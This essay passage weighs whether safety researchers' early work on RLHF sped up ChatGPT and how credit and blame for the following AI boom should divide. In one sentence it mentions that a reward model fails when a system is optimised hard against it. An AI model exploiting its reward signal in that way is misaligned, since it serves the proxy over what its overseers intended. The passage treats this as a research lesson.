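This position is consistent, but it depends on how much longer other groups would have taken. The safety team had a convincing result with language by September 2020, and the parallel work suggests that others might have needed a few months to perhaps two years more. If they had needed only a few months, they would have caught up well before ChatGPT, and the head start would have been useful mainly for research. If they had needed two years, they would have reached the same point in September 2022, only two months before ChatGPT came out. Others might have moved faster with better models, but OpenAI took more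 than two years to get from its summaries to ChatGPT, so a delay that long would probably have held back a commercial chatbot trained with RLHF.

If RLHF would have been developed soon anyway, safety researchers also deserve less credit for it. Their head start was valuable only if they used it well, and most of the work meant to follow RLHF turned out to need larger models than they had. Christiano has called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. The researchers did learn how to get reliable judgements from labellers and how a reward model fails when a system is optimised hard against it, which was useful but much less than he had hoped for.

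Critics face the same trade-off. If RLHF was decisive for ChatGPT and nobody else would have built it for years, then safety researchers bear much of the blame for the boom that followed, but they also deserve much of the credit for ChatGPT being fairly polite and usually refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who thinks other companies would soon have trained something similar has to assign them less blame and less credit.
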